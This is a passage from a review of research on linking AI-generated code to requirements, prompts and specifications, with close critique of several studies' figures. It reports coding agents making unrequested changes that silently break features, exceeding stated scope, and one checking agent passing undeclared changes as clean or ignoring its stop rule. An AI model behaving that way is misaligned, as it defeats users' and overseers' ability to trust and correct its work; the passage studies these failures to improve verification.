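Twenty developers each did two programming tasks, one with NaturalEdit and one with a reduced version that had a fixed summary, no links, and no help with editing the summary. They completed 95.0% of the work correctly with NaturalEdit and 81.7% with the reduced version, in similar times (21 and 19 minutes). Each task had three parts, so these percentages would correspond to 57 and 49 correct parts out of 60. Tang and colleagues report a significance test for the times but none for correctness in their main results.

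The reduced version lacked three features at once, so the gain can't be credited to the links. Its users also made 95 of 111 changes by instructing the model directly rather than through the summary, so in effect the study compared NaturalEdit with ordinary prompting.

The interaction logs show that developers inspected the links 488 times, more often than they did anything else. An inspection means hovering over a phrase for at least half a second. After 44 of the 68 code changes the model generated, the developers' first action was to inspect the links. This suggests that developers will use links to check a change without being asked to, at least in a 25-minute session soon after a tutorial. The logs don't show whether they found any errors this way.

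More worryingly, the logs show that developers approved 79 summary changes and left 58 of them exactly as the model had proposed. Those proposals may have been right, and some developers did catch bad ones, such as a plan to list particular months by name where the task needed a general rule for formatting dates. But Tang and colleagues could not determine how often a proposal did not match the instruction, or how often developers noticed. They acknowledge that a readable summary may make people feel in control while hiding an error.

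### Linking the user's own words

Neither the Excel add-in nor NaturalEdit shows which words of the original request led to a given piece of code. Programmers want to know this when something breaks. For *CoLadder*, Yen, Zhu and colleagues (2023) interviewed six experienced programmers, who all had trouble moving between a long prompt and the code it produced. One found it "difficult to find which part [of the prompt] is causing the error" and would sometimes discard everything and start again.

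CoLadder has the programmer write the prompt as a tree of short instructions, such as "Train Regression Model" with "Partition the Dataset" beneath it. The model returns its code divided by instruction, so these are declared links. Selecting an instruction highlights its code and folds the rest, and editing an instruction regenerates the code for it and everything beneath it. If the dataset is partitioned wrongly, the programmer knows which instruction to change. This works less well when the code doesn't divide the way the task does. A plot that the programmer considers part of "model evaluation" may need code elsewhere, particularly in projects with many files.

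In a study with 12 programmers, six finished their task correctly with CoLadder and three with a conventional assistant that generated code from comments. One person submitted a wrong solution with CoLadder, compared with three with the assistant. People were slower with CoLadder, averaging 11.7 minutes of the 12 allowed, compared with 10.1 with the assistant. The sample is too small to establish much. Participants rated CoLadder far better for evaluating code, but the study did not measure how quickly they traced an error to the instruction behind it, which the interviews had identified as difficult.

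Participants also relied on a feature that summarises the generated code as a list of steps. One was confident that the code would be correct if the steps were correct. Given Khatib's results, that is risky to assume, particularly with the GPT-4 model that CoLadder used.

### Assumptions, plan and code

Many errors start with something the user never mentioned, so links to the user's words cannot expose them. *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition* (Kazemitabaar, Grossman and colleagues, 2024) presents two tools that have the model write down its assumptions. Phasewise divides an analysis into three editable parts: assumptions about each relevant column of the data, a plan, and the code. Stepwise goes through the analysis one step at a time and shows the assumptions and code for each step.

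One test question asked for the five most highly rated products by Nivea. The data listed several Nivea sub-brands and had ratings in a format that needed cleaning, and the model overlooked both. The user can correct the first mistake by editing an assumption about the brand column. However, the list contains only the assumptions that the model wrote. In another task, the data included dramas whose genre was "Unknown". One participant noticed this in a table of statistics that Phasewise displays for each column, and then edited the assumption.

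Eighteen experienced data analysts used both tools and an ordinary chat version. The researchers chose six tasks that the model always got wrong without help, and told participants that their job was to find its mistakes. Participants made 36 attempts with each tool.

| | Chat | Phasewise | Stepwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared finished with an error remaining | 13 | 10 | 8 |
| Not solved within 15 minutes | 1 | 2 | 4 |
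| Average time, in minutes | 9.1 | 11.0 | 9.8 |

Participants said that checking was significantly easier with Phasewise and Stepwise and that they felt more in control. They also accepted fewer wrong answers with these tools, but neither that difference nor the difference in time was statistically significant. The study may have been too small to detect a real benefit. Still, experienced analysts who knew they were looking for errors declared a task finished while something was still wrong in 31 of 108 attempts. This probably happens more often at work than in a study about verification.

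The tools also had trouble keeping their parts consistent. When a participant changed an early assumption, the tool regenerated everything after it and dropped any edits the participant had made there. It kept the old version in a separate tab, but one participant was surprised to find an edit missing, and others avoided changing early assumptions. Another worried about having to reread everything after each small change. One participant suggested that the tool instead mark the later parts that an edit had made invalid and leave them in place.

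### Changes that nobody requested

A more general problem with regeneration is that a change can do what the user asked and also break something else. *Direct Manipulation and Natural Language Programming, Together at Last?* (Ziegler, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in a study where 18 people, most of them data journalists, programmed interactive maps. One participant, using GitHub Copilot with GPT-5, had a map of American power plants with symbols sized by capacity. For the last task, colouring the plants by category, Copilot's new code applied the colours correctly but made all the symbols the same size. Other participants also lost features they had already got working.

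A correct link from the request for colours to the code for colours would not have revealed this. There was no component left to click on, as with the booking form's missing cancellation page, and the latest request didn't mention sizing. The participant could see the damage on the map, but a calculation that lost a filter in the same way might still produce a believable number.

Unrequested changes are common even when nothing breaks. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) planted one or two small bugs in each of 400 short Python functions, so they knew the smallest possible repair. For one bug that needed a single changed line, GPT-5.4 added 60 lines of extra checks and data handling. Across the models they tested, the average successful repair changed about 20% more of the function's code than necessary. Asking the model to keep as much of the original code as possible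 reduced this to 13%, and slightly more of the repairs worked. The extra changes give users more code to review, but they are not evidence of lost features, because the successful repairs all passed the functions' tests.

NaturalEdit offers some protection because, after each change, it shows the altered lines of code beside the altered parts of the summary. One participant compared this to looking for accidental changes before merging code. The code display is more dependable than the summary display, because a program marks every difference between the old and new code, while the summary contains only what the model included. Expert raters gave the marked changes in the most detailed paragraph summaries only 3.75 out of 5 for making the important ones stand out. An extension could flag any altered line that no approved change in the summary accounts for. This would have flagged the deleted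 sizing code if the links between the summary and the code were right.

People may not read a description of the changes. Copilot sometimes supplied one with its code, but Ziegler and colleagues found that participants largely ignored it. In their own tool, the model can only choose from a fixed set of edits, such as selecting the data column that controls colour. Each edit appears as a changed setting in the same panel that people use to edit the map by hand. When one participant asked for data grouped in increments of 0.25, the panel immediately showed that the model had chosen equal intervals instead.

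All 18 participants reproduced a published map with this tool, while only nine did so with Copilot in the 30 minutes allowed. This is weak evidence about the model's structured edits, because participants made 94% of their edits by hand. The approach also requires somebody to define the possible edits in advance, which is feasible for maps but not for software in general. In an ordinary program, the easiest way to notice the lost symbol sizes would be to keep a list of everything the user had asked for and check it again after every change.

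## Requirement numbers written into generated code

Specification-driven development starts from such a list. The developer and a coding agent (an AI system that edits files and runs commands across a whole project) first write down what the software should do, and the agent then writes code from that document. In *Specification-Driven Development as the Foundation of AI-Native Enterprise Software Engineering*, Alenezi (2026) contrasts this with "vibe coding", in which people describe what they want in conversation and accept the code if it seems to work.

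GitHub's *Spec Kit*, a toolkit for this way of working, divides the process into specification, plan, tasks and implementation. Each phase produces a text file that the agent reads in the next phase. For the booking form, the specification would contain the four requirements, the plan might name the database, and the task list might include "add a party-size menu to the booking page".

The practice is new but already common. *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) found 470,795 specification files in 73,030 public projects on GitHub, and 92% of those files first appeared in 2026. One attraction is that a file outlasts the chat, so colleagues can review it and later agents can read it. Another is that a written scope seems to restrain agents. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (Abdo and Brom, 2026) cites a pilot by Qu and colleagues with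 76 pairs of scenarios. Without a scope statement, the agent went beyond the request in 17.1% of runs. It never did so when the prompt ended by stating what the agent was authorised to do and what was out of scope.

### Where three tools keep their links

A numbered specification helps with tracing only if something connects the numbers to the code. *Citation Discipline in Spec-Driven Development* (Panda, 2026) compares three tools that handle this differently.

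| | traceSDD | Spec Kit | OpenSpec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form of the specification | Requirements with three-part numbers | User stories, numbered requirements and acceptance scenarios | Descriptions of what each part of the system does, with scenarios |
| Place of the links | A comment on every non-trivial line of code | The chain from specification to plan to tasks, with nothing in the code | Separate files, or file names in the task list |
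| Comparison of code and specification | A program looks for numbers that the specification lacks | An agent compares them on request | An agent compares them on request |

With traceSDD, the model writes the requirement numbers as it generates the code, so they are declared links. According to Panda, OpenSpec's links are separate files, written after the code, that match line ranges to sections of the specification. In the projects that Agarwal and colleagues collected, OpenSpec's task lists also name the code files that each task concerns. The researchers extracted 435,401 of these references and checked whether each file existed, but have not yet reported how many did.

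A requirement number written in a comment moves with its line when somebody edits the code, whereas a line number stored elsewhere can end up pointing to the wrong line. A link that records only the file name survives such edits, but the user has to search a file that may be hundreds of lines long.

Spec Kit and OpenSpec rely on an agent for most of the checking. A guide to Spec Kit on Mintlify describes a command, run before implementation, that looks for requirements without a task. It could reveal that no task covers cancellation, but not that the agent later skipped a task that did. OpenSpec's "validate" command checks the structure of the documents. The instructions for its "verify" command direct the agent to compare the finished implementation with the specifications, tasks and design. The agent has to match code to requirements after generation, so the matches are as uncertain as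 other recovered links.

### Looking for numbers that do not exist

Suppose R1 to R4 of the booking form become REQ-001.1.1 to REQ-001.4.1. In traceSDD's format, part of the generated code might look like this:

```
def book(customer, date, time, party):        # [REQ-001.1.1]
    if party > 10:                            # [REQ-001.4.1]
        raise ValueError("Party too large")   # [REQ-001.4.1]
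    save(customer.name, customer.mobile)      # [REQ-001.2.1]
    send_offers(customer.mobile)              # [REQ-099.1.1]
```

A short program collects the numbers from the code and from the specification and compares the two lists:

```
In the code:              001.1.1  001.2.1           001.4.1  099.1.1
In the specification:     001.1.1  001.2.1  001.3.1  001.4.1

Only in the code:           099.1.1
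Only in the specification:  001.3.1
```

The line that sends offers cites requirement 099.1.1, which is not in the specification, so checking the code's numbers against the specification flags that line. Checking the specification's numbers against the code shows that no line cites 001.3.1, the requirement for the missing cancellation. Panda tested only the first check.

The check is fast and needs no AI, but it compares only the numbers. The party limit of ten passes because its number is real, even though the requirement allows only eight. The offers line would also have passed if the model had labelled it REQ-001.2.1, the requirement that mentions a mobile number. If the model had left that line unnumbered, the check would have had nothing to compare. When a number comes at the end of a line, the model writes it after the code, so it may pick a requirement that seems to fit, much as a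 chatbot can cite a document it did not use.

### What Panda's experiments measured

Panda gave 20 Python tasks to Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 50 others to GLM-5-turbo. The tasks ranged from small utilities, such as an email validator, to programs spread over several files. Each model did its tasks under four conditions. Two used the same numbered specification, but only one included an instruction to cite the numbers in the code. The other two used specifications in the Spec Kit and OpenSpec formats. Each task was run in three separate sessions per condition, producing 840 programs.

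To test the check, Panda added unrequested code to one of the three versions of each program. This code included functions that no requirement mentioned, imports of extra modules, such as a logging module, and needless refinements, such as caching. None of it broke the programs' tests, so testing alone would have missed it.

| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GLM-5-turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted additions caught, with numbers in the code | 86.4% | 88.0% |
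| False alarms | 0% | 0% |
| Similarity between runs, with numbers in the code | 0.535 | 0.510 |
| Similarity, same specification without numbers in the code | 0.745 | 0.644 |
| Similarity, OpenSpec's format | 0.487 | 0.480 |
| Similarity, Spec Kit's format | 0.460 | 0.434 |

The detection rates are high, but the inserted lines carried invented numbers such as REQ-099.1.1, which are exactly what the check is designed to detect. The experiment therefore shows that a program can find a planted number, but not how often the check would catch something a model added unprompted.

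In 210 checks of programs without inserted additions, neither model ever cited a requirement number that was missing from the specification, so there were no false alarms. But this also suggests that the check might not catch much. If models rarely invent numbers, an unrequested feature is more likely to have no number or a real one, and the check misses both. Panda did not test real numbers attached to the wrong code.

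Panda reports that in the Claude experiment, the check caught every addition in 15 of the 20 tasks, but only 66.7%, 25.0%, 66.7% and 20.0% of additions in tasks 17 to 20, because some of the added lines had no number. If Panda numbered the tasks in the order the paper describes them, all four are among the five large programs with several files. That would be a serious weakness, because people most need help checking large programs. Panda recommends also flagging every non-trivial line that lacks a number, which would be easy to do.

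The results table also gives a detection rate of 100% for each of the three types of addition, but totals of 86.4% and 88.0%. If every type had a rate of 100%, the total would too. The figures for the separate types may leave out the unnumbered lines, but Panda does not explain the difference.

Panda reports a detection rate of zero for the other three conditions. The design guaranteed this, because the search looked for requirement numbers and the code in those conditions had none. Panda used the specification formats of Spec Kit and OpenSpec but does not describe running either tool's own comparison of code and specification. The zeros are therefore not evidence that traceSDD catches more than those tools would in normal use.

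Asking for requirement numbers also made the code less consistent between sessions. Panda scored the similarity of programs from separate sessions on a scale from 0 to 1, and the score fell considerably with both models. Panda attributes this to the model placing the numbers differently each time. But Panda removed all comments before comparing the programs, so the position of the numbers can't have lowered the score directly. The instruction must have changed the code itself, perhaps because the model arranged it differently to make each line fit a requirement. With GLM-5-turbo, the drop was largest on easy tasks and not statistically significant on hard ones.

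Two different programs can both be right, so lower similarity matters mainly to people who regenerate code often and then have more changes to review. All the programs passed their tests in all four conditions, so the requirement numbers did no visible harm. But the tests were too easy to show whether citing requirements improves a model's code.

The experiments included no users, so they provide no evidence on whether a person who follows REQ-001.4.1 from the code to the specification would notice that ten should be eight.

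### Making a dead link stop the build

A number in a comment can also become outdated. If the boat owner withdraws the cancellation requirement, comments that cite it stay in the code until somebody runs a check. Schlathölter's system, ReqToCode, leaves this to the compiler, because the code refers to an element generated for each requirement. For the party limit, the reference might look like this:

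```
if party > 10:
    trace(R4)
    return REJECTED
```

When somebody withdraws the requirement, ReqToCode first marks R4 as deprecated. The program still compiles, but developers see a warning wherever the code uses R4. After a grace period, ReqToCode deletes R4, and any remaining `trace(R4)` stops the program from compiling, as a misspelled variable would. A reference to an invented requirement also stops it from compiling, so the compiler does the job of Panda's check too.

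The compiler still accepts the limit of ten, because it checks only that R4 exists. The program would still compile if a developer deleted the test of the party size but left `trace(R4)` in place. Schlathölter acknowledges that the system also can't detect code that should refer to a requirement but doesn't, so an unlabelled line that sends offers would compile too.

A changed requirement is harder to handle than a deleted one. If the owner corrects R4 from eight people to six to match the boat's licence, its name stays the same and nothing fails. Schlathölter proposes comparing dates to catch such changes. In the paper's example, a requirement to check the range of a sensor reading changes on 18 February to cover the unit as well, but the code that refers to it dates from 29 January, so the system flags the pair for review. It would also flag code newer than its requirement, in case somebody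 changed the behaviour without updating the specification. Taken literally, these two rules would flag almost every link, since one date is nearly always later. A usable version would need to record when somebody last compared the code with the requirement.

Schlathölter supports the design with a worked example and a tool called Ariadne, which traces its own requirements this way. No experiment measures how many errors the design prevents. Ariadne generates elements for Java, C and C++. Python, the language of Panda's tasks, doesn't check names before a program runs, so it would need an additional tool.

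*The Spec Growth Engine* (Grabowski, 2026) applies a similar rule to whole files. Every source file must belong to a part of the specification, and every part must declare which other parts it uses. If a file belongs to no part, or if code imports something undeclared, the system blocks the change from being merged into the project. These checks would stop an agent from adding a separate file for sending offers, but not from adding the same feature to the booking page's file.

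The design rules out divergence between specification and code only in the structure it checks, although Grabowski calls such divergence "a structural impossibility". Changing the limit from eight to ten, for example, affects neither the file's ownership nor its imports. The system warns when it finds no test for behaviour the specification describes, but this warning does not block the change.

### Whether specifications and code stay aligned

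GitHub's *Spec-driven development with AI*, which announced Spec Kit, describes specifications as "living, executable artifacts" that evolve with the project. To compare such promises with practice, Agarwal and colleagues interviewed 21 practitioners, eight of whom had built tools of this kind, and examined 266 active projects.

Most of the practitioners had seen specifications and code diverge. Eight described agents that departed from the specification while implementing it, and seven described specifications that became outdated because later changes affected only the code. Agarwal and colleagues give the example of a specification that says a login session expires after 30 minutes. The code is wrong if the agent writes 60, but the specification is wrong if the team later decides on 60 and changes only the code. In both cases, a link connects the 60 in the code to the 30 in the specification,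 and only someone who knows what the team intended can tell which to correct.

These interviews show that divergence happens, but not how often, and the figures from the projects don't settle this either. A single recorded commit doesn't establish that a specification was never revised, because OpenSpec writes a new file for every change and later moves it to an archive, which restarts the file's recorded history. Of all the specification files, 81.5% have only one recorded commit, compared with 47.4% of the OpenSpec files meant to describe the current system. Even a file that nobody has touched is still correct if the behaviour it describes hasn't changed.

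In a wider set of 581 projects, 81.2% of the proposed changes that modified a specification also modified code, so people often update the two together. But Agarwal and colleagues collected only changes that touched a specification, so their data leave out the most important cases here, where somebody changed the code and forgot the specification. Measuring decay would require checking whether the described behaviour had changed, which they leave to future work.

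One likely cause of decay is that many specifications name implementation details. An estimated 77.6% of specifications contain details of how to build the software, and three-quarters of those name specific functions, files, library versions or similar items. These names serve as informal trace links because they help a reader find the code. But they become outdated when a developer renames a function, even if the software still does exactly what the user wanted.

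An outdated specification can mislead coding agents as well as human readers. Abdo and Brom cite an experiment with 320 runs of two coding agents in projects whose instruction files no longer matched the code. When nothing corrected the outdated instructions, the agents followed them rather than the existing code in 90.1% of their choices.

The tools' own checks mostly happen when a change is complete, and only if somebody asks for them. Some practitioners had built further checks, such as scheduled reviews by an agent. These were costly and not always dependable, and one tool maker said a verification command worked about half the time. More thorough checking may be worth the effort. Abdo and Brom describe a case study by Abenhaim in which an agent revised a specification in 14 rounds and then checked the code against it in 17 more. These rounds led to 201 corrections before anyone ran the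 program, but this was a single restructuring of one codebase.

The specifications that requirement numbers point to may also be wrong. Agents drafted most of the specifications in Agarwal and colleagues' study. Seven practitioners reviewed them in full, seven read them partially, and five left most of the review to other agents. If a model misunderstands a request, it can write the same mistake into the specification, the code and the tests. Every requirement number would then be correct and the tests would pass, even though the code would not do what the user asked.

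Some workflows also have the agent declare in advance which files each task will change. Abdo and Brom studied nine pieces of work that they had done this way, including software, books and a research paper. After each group of tasks, the main agent compared the current files with a list made at the start to find changes that no task had declared. It was supposed to stop if it found any.

The agent recorded undeclared changes in 11 of 247 checks, but it stopped in only four of those cases. Most of the changes came from requests that Abdo and Brom made during the work or from the surrounding software. The agents that carried out the tasks left only one undeclared change in the folder for the finished work, and the check caught it. The true number was higher than recorded, because the main agent passed some changes as clean or added them to its list of expected files.

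In this small study of the researchers' own projects, the rule was easy to ignore because the same model had to follow it, check whether it had done so and decide what to do about violations. An instruction to label every line with a requirement number is similarly easy to ignore unless a separate program rejects lines without one.

### Linking code to prompts

Many people never write a specification, so their prompts are the only record of what they wanted. *Tracybot* (Khval, Albu and colleagues, 2026), a bachelor's thesis, describes a tool that links each line of generated code to the prompt that led to it. The tool works with the coding agent OpenCode. It saves a copy of the project's files immediately before and after each of the agent's edits, and the difference between the copies shows which lines the agent changed. It stores the copies out of sight in Git, the system most programmers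 use to record versions of their code. In the editor, the user can open a separate view that highlights the agent's lines and displays the prompts behind them.

The tool records these links as the agent works, so it doesn't depend on the model to report its sources or on matching lines to prompts afterwards. But a link shows only that the agent changed a line in response to a particular prompt. If a user asks for a mobile-number field and the agent also adds a box for text-message offers, both link to the same prompt. The user still has to read the prompt and notice that it doesn't mention offers.

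Users often discuss a plan with an agent over several messages and then tell it to go ahead. A tool that stored only the last message would link the code to little more than an approval, so Tracybot groups the planning messages with the one that triggered the change.

Deciding when a link should change proved harder. If a later edit only reformats a line, the original prompt still explains it, but if the edit changes what the line does, the link should point to the new author or prompt. Tracybot measures how similar the old and new text are and keeps the old link if the similarity is above a threshold. Khval and colleagues showed 24 people examples of the results. More than 83% agreed with the tool in every example except one, and Khval and colleagues concluded from that exception that no fixed threshold is reliable. In the booking form, changing a limit from 8 to 10 changes the rule but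 barely alters the text, while reformatting can alter a lot of text without changing what the code does.

People who saw the tool also objected to labelling each line as either human or AI, because programmers often revise generated code. They wanted to see the history of a line instead of a single author. They also worried about how much storage years of prompts would need and that managers might use the records to monitor staff.

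This feedback comes from a focus group of seven people who watched a presentation and from the survey, in which most respondents were students looking at screenshots. Khval and colleagues did not observe anyone using the tool, so it remains unknown whether seeing the prompts helps people find errors.

Tracybot's list of all earlier prompts could help with the power-plant map that lost its symbol sizes. The list includes prompts whose code has completely disappeared, so it would still show the request to size the symbols by capacity, with no surviving lines. This wouldn't prove that the feature was gone, because the agent might have rewritten it in response to a later prompt, but it would give the user a reason to check.

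## Links recovered after the software has been generated

Requirement numbers help only if the model writes them along with the code, and Tracybot links lines to prompts only if it is running while the code is generated. Plenty of generated software has neither kind of link, so tracing it requires matching the finished code to the requirements. Researchers have been automating this for more than two decades, first by comparing vocabulary and more recently with language models.

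Most of these methods assume that written requirements exist. A user who typed two sentences into a coding tool and got back a whole project has little to match the code against. *UserTrace* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that writes requirements from the code and links the two. The user can then read what the software apparently does and compare that with what they wanted.

### How UserTrace reads a project

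UserTrace combines ordinary program analysis with four agents, each of them a language model with its own instructions. It works in three phases:

1. A parser splits the project into classes, functions and similar pieces, and records which pieces depend on which. It then puts them in order, so that each piece comes after the ones it relies on.
2. An agent called the Code Reviewer describes each piece in technical terms, using the code and the descriptions of whatever that piece depends on. It then combines these into one description per file.
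3. A clustering algorithm groups files that are closely connected. For each group, the Writer turns the technical descriptions into requirements that an ordinary user could understand. The Searcher looks up unfamiliar business terms on the web, and the Verifier checks the drafts against the code and sends them back if they need work.

In one example, the technical description is that a function compares a typed password with a stored one, and the user-level requirement is that people can log in securely. The links run from the requirement to the technical descriptions and from there to the code.

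For the booking form, UserTrace would probably write a requirement about sending special offers, and the owner would see at once that nobody had asked for it. It could not write one about the missing cancellation page, so the owner would still have to compare the list with R1 to R4 to notice the omission. The party limit of ten might also go unmentioned, because the Writer is supposed to leave out technical detail.

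### Precision, recall and F1

Two numbers describe how well a tool recovers links. *Precision* is the share of the tool's links that are correct. *Recall* is the share of all correct links that the tool finds. A tool can raise its recall by proposing more links, but usually at the cost of precision. F1 combines the two:

```
F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
```

F1 is low if either precision or recall is low. With a precision of 100% and a recall of 10%, the ordinary average would be 55%, but F1 is about 18%.

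Jin and colleagues tested UserTrace on three older systems that already had reference requirements and links. The table shows UserTrace's results with GPT-4o, the model that produced the best links, beside the best result from five earlier methods.

| System | Precision | Recall | F1 | Best earlier method, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eTour (tourism) | 43.6% | 30.2% | 35.7% | 34.8% |
| eAnci (local government) | 17.3% | 18.5% | 17.9% | 15.7% |
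| SMOS (schools) | 14.0% | 15.2% | 14.6% | 19.1% |

These are poor results, and on SMOS a method from 2021 did better. The scoring was also fairly lenient. UserTrace writes new requirements, which have no reference links, so Jin and colleagues compared the set of code linked to each new requirement with the sets linked to the reference requirements. They accepted the new set if its overlap with one of the reference sets was at least half. For example, if the right files are B, C and D, a requirement linked to A, B and C passes with one wrong file and one missing, because two of the four files involved are in both sets.

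With the right model, UserTrace's requirements were much better than its links. Using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it reached an F1 of 89% for matching eTour's reference requirements. Using GPT-4o, which produced the best links, it reached only 23%, one of the lowest scores.

### A study with three participants

Jin and colleagues also asked three people with at least four years' experience in software development to describe a program they wanted. Kiro, Amazon's coding tool, generated the projects. The participants judged whether the projects met the requirements, once without UserTrace and once with it. Their average accuracy rose from 63% to 85%, and their average time fell from 292 seconds to 188. Each of the three was faster and more accurate with UserTrace.

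Three participants are too few to support a strong conclusion. If each had been equally likely to do better with or without UserTrace, all three would still have done better with it one time in eight. Jin and colleagues don't report the order of the sessions, so some of the gain may have come from seeing the same project a second time. The participants were also experienced developers, while the tool is mainly meant for people who can't read code.

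The study doesn't separate the effect of the links from that of the plain-language requirements either. Given how many links were wrong in the other tests, the requirements probably accounted for most of the effect. Average confidence rose from 3.3 to 4.7 out of 5, although participants still got about one judgement in seven wrong. The results justify a larger study, preferably with people who can't program.

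### How accurate other methods are

*Evaluating the Use of LLMs for Documentation to Code Traceability* (Alor, Khatoonabadi and Shihab, 2025) reports much higher figures for linking software documentation to code. The study used two open-source projects begun after May 2024, so that the models were unlikely to have seen them in training. The best model achieved an F1 of 79.4% on one project and 80.4% on the other, compared with 54.2% and 69.3% for the best older method.

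The models also had to explain each link. Depending on the model and project, 42.9% to 71.1% of the explanations were fully correct, and over 97% were at least partly correct. An explanation can therefore name the right function but misdescribe what it does, which matters to a user who reads the explanation instead of the code. Some of the false links arose because the model assumed that two things with similar names were related.

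Documentation is easier to link to code than requirements are, because people write it about code that exists and often mention functions by name. A requirement may share no words with the code that implements it. *Rethinking Requirement-to-Code Traceability Through Single-Agent and Multi-Agent Approaches* (Banerjee, Abualhaija and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from eTour, in which a tourist leaves feedback about a site. Six files implement this, but methods that first search for similar text find only the two whose wording is close to the requirement, so they don't pass the other four to the language model.

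Newer models can read a whole project at once, so Banerjee and colleagues skipped the search. They gave a model one requirement and all the code, and told it to "prefer false positives over false negatives". In another version, one agent argued for links, a second argued against them and a third decided. The table shows averages over three projects. F2 gives more weight to recall than F1 does. The F1 values are approximate because they are calculated from the average precision and recall.

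| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | F2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search for similar files, then judge each | 43.6% | 42.3% | 43% | 41.5% |
| Read all the code at once | 17.8% | 80.9% | 29% | 46.3% |
| Debate between agents | 24.5% | 71.0% | 36% | 49.5% |

The search method has the best F1 and the worst F2. Banerjee and colleagues prefer F2, which makes sense if a person will review every link, because deleting a wrong link is easier than finding a missed one. But more than four in five links from the single reading were wrong, and the reviewer would have to delete them all. The debate reduced the number of links to review by about 30% on two projects and by half on the third.

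Even a careful reviewer may struggle to tell which links are right. *AEGIS* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller that uses both a validator and a logging utility. The validator may carry out a check that the requirement calls for, while the logging utility serves many features and has little to do with any one of them. The paper's method considers both wording and which files call each other, and it limits the total number of links people must review. On 13 projects, it improved F1 by about 6% over text matching that returned the same number of links.

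One 2026 paper, *R2Code* (Wang, Mao and colleagues), does report high accuracy on requirements, with F1 values of 71% to 76% on five projects, though these are still below the best documentation results. For a medical system called iTrust, it lists 1,156 correct links in the reference data and the same number of correct links found by its tool. That would be a recall of 100%, but the paper reports 70.5%. Until somebody explains the difference, these results are not good evidence that the problem has become easier.

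Results with the newest models can also look better because the studies measure less. In *Large Language Models for Requirements Engineering*, Dąbrowski, Mallya and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.5 to find developers' chat messages about particular tasks in the Rust programming language project. With the better prompt, 91% of the messages it ranked in the top five for each task were relevant. They could not measure recall, the share of all relevant messages that it found, because nobody had identified every relevant message among the more than 80,000. A developer can use such a tool to find out why something was built, but can't conclude from an empty search that nobody discussed it.

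### What a missing link means

Recall matters most to a user who is looking for omissions. Suppose a specification has 50 requirements, the generated code implements 45 of them, and a tool recovers links with 80% recall, which here means it finds a link for 36 of the 45 implemented requirements.

| | Link found | No link |
|---|---|---|
| Implemented (45) | 36 | 9 |
| Missing (5) | 0 | 5 |
| Total (50) | 36 | 14 |

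Fourteen requirements have no link, but the software omits only five of them, so nearly two-thirds of the missing links are false alarms. The tool is still useful because the user can find all five omissions by checking 14 requirements instead of 50.

Raising recall to 95% would leave about two false alarms, so five of the seven blanks would be real omissions. Better code generation, however, makes a larger share of the blanks false alarms. If the model implements 49 of the 50 requirements and recall is still 80%, the user has to check about 11 blanks to find one omission. Users may well stop checking after a few lists like that.

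The example assumes that missing features attract no false links, which is the zero in the table. This is optimistic for a tool with low precision. With the single reading that Banerjee and colleagues tested, wrong links outnumbered right ones by more than four to one. If two of the five missing features each get a link to a vaguely related file, they drop off the list of blanks, and a user who checks only the blanks will miss them. An instruction to find as many links as possible suits a user who wants to see all the code related to a requirement, but it can hide missing features from a user who is looking for them.

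Published recall figures can't be applied directly to this example because they usually count each pair of a requirement and a file. If a tool finds two of the six files for the tourist's feedback, its recall for that requirement is 33%, but the requirement isn't blank. There may therefore be fewer false alarms than the published recall suggests, although the user would still see only a third of the files relevant to the feedback.

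### Matching user stories to app screens

The same problem arises on a smaller scale in prototyping tools such as Figma, which designers use to draw app screens. In the user-story tool by Kolthoff and colleagues, described near the start, a model decides whether a screen implements each story and which components do so. The model also gives a probability for each decision, which the tool could use to show designers the doubtful cases first. The proposed design lets designers mark wrong decisions and uses these corrections to improve the model, but Kolthoff and colleagues had not built this part when they published the proposal in 2024.

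The 50-requirement example assumed that missing features attract no false links, but GPT-4's error rates in the test with deleted features make that assumption unnecessary. At those rates, a designer with 45 implemented stories and 5 missing ones would get a list of about nine "missing" stories, of which four would really be missing. The fifth missing story would be listed as implemented, where the designer has little reason to look for it.

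The designer should be able to correct the five false alarms quickly, because they can see the screen and know what the components are for. To catch the fifth omission, they would also have to check the stories that the tool marked as implemented. Highlighting the matching components would help, since odd matches would stand out.

The error rates may be lower than they would be in real projects. To create the test data, participants looked at 60 existing app screens, wrote stories for them and marked the components that belonged to each story, so their wording probably stayed close to the labels on the screen. In practice, people often write the stories before anyone has designed a screen, and the stories keep changing. Kolthoff and colleagues cite a study in which fewer than half of the later stories had content that could be fully traced to the initial ones. Recovered links have an advantage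 here, because the tool can run the matching again after each change.

A still screen also can't show how an app behaves. Kolthoff therefore developed a second method, in which an agent operates the running app and judges from the results whether it meets a requirement. With the booking form, the agent could try to book for nine people. If the form accepted the booking, it would violate R4, and a link from R4 to the party-size menu would not reveal this.

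### Tracing a scientific analysis item by item

Scientific code needs close checking because a small change in what it includes can alter the result without causing an error. Hammad and Nojiri (2026), in *Articulating Assumptions in AI-Generated Scientific Analyses through Task Decomposition*, built a system for analyzing particle collider data. The physicist lists instructions, such as which particles to select and which quantities to plot, and a model generates the analysis in Python. An agent called the tracer then reports how the code carries out each instruction.

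One instruction was to select photons above a certain momentum and within a certain range of angles. The tracer quoted the expression that does this, named the function that supplies the photons and gave its line numbers. A second agent compares these reports with the instructions and flags possible mismatches for a person to review.

Hammad and Nojiri audited the tracer's output for 50 runs, ten for each of five analyses, using Qwen3-14B, a small model that can run on local hardware. Of 1,303 items, 28 contained a claim about something that wasn't in the code, and the tracer missed 10 others. It also made two errors about where a value came from, so at most 40 items, or about 3%, were faulty.

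The errors were unevenly spread. In all ten runs of one analysis, the tracer wrongly reported that the code built combined objects from pairs of particles. Comparing repeated runs would not have exposed this error. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, did not make it on the same code.

The 3% also excludes many of the conditions for keeping a collision, which Hammad and Nojiri scored separately. The code often states such a condition in reverse, for example by skipping any collision with a mass below 105 or above 160. If the tracer reports only "below 105 or above 160", a reader may think the code keeps those collisions. Of 90 conditions, the tracer fully described 49. For 25 it gave the condition without saying that the code skips collisions that match it, and for 15 it named only the quantity. The remaining condition wasn't in the code. The tracer was weakest on these conditions, which physicists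 most need it to describe because they largely determine the result of an analysis.

Three recurring errors in the generated code show what the tracer and the second agent could catch.

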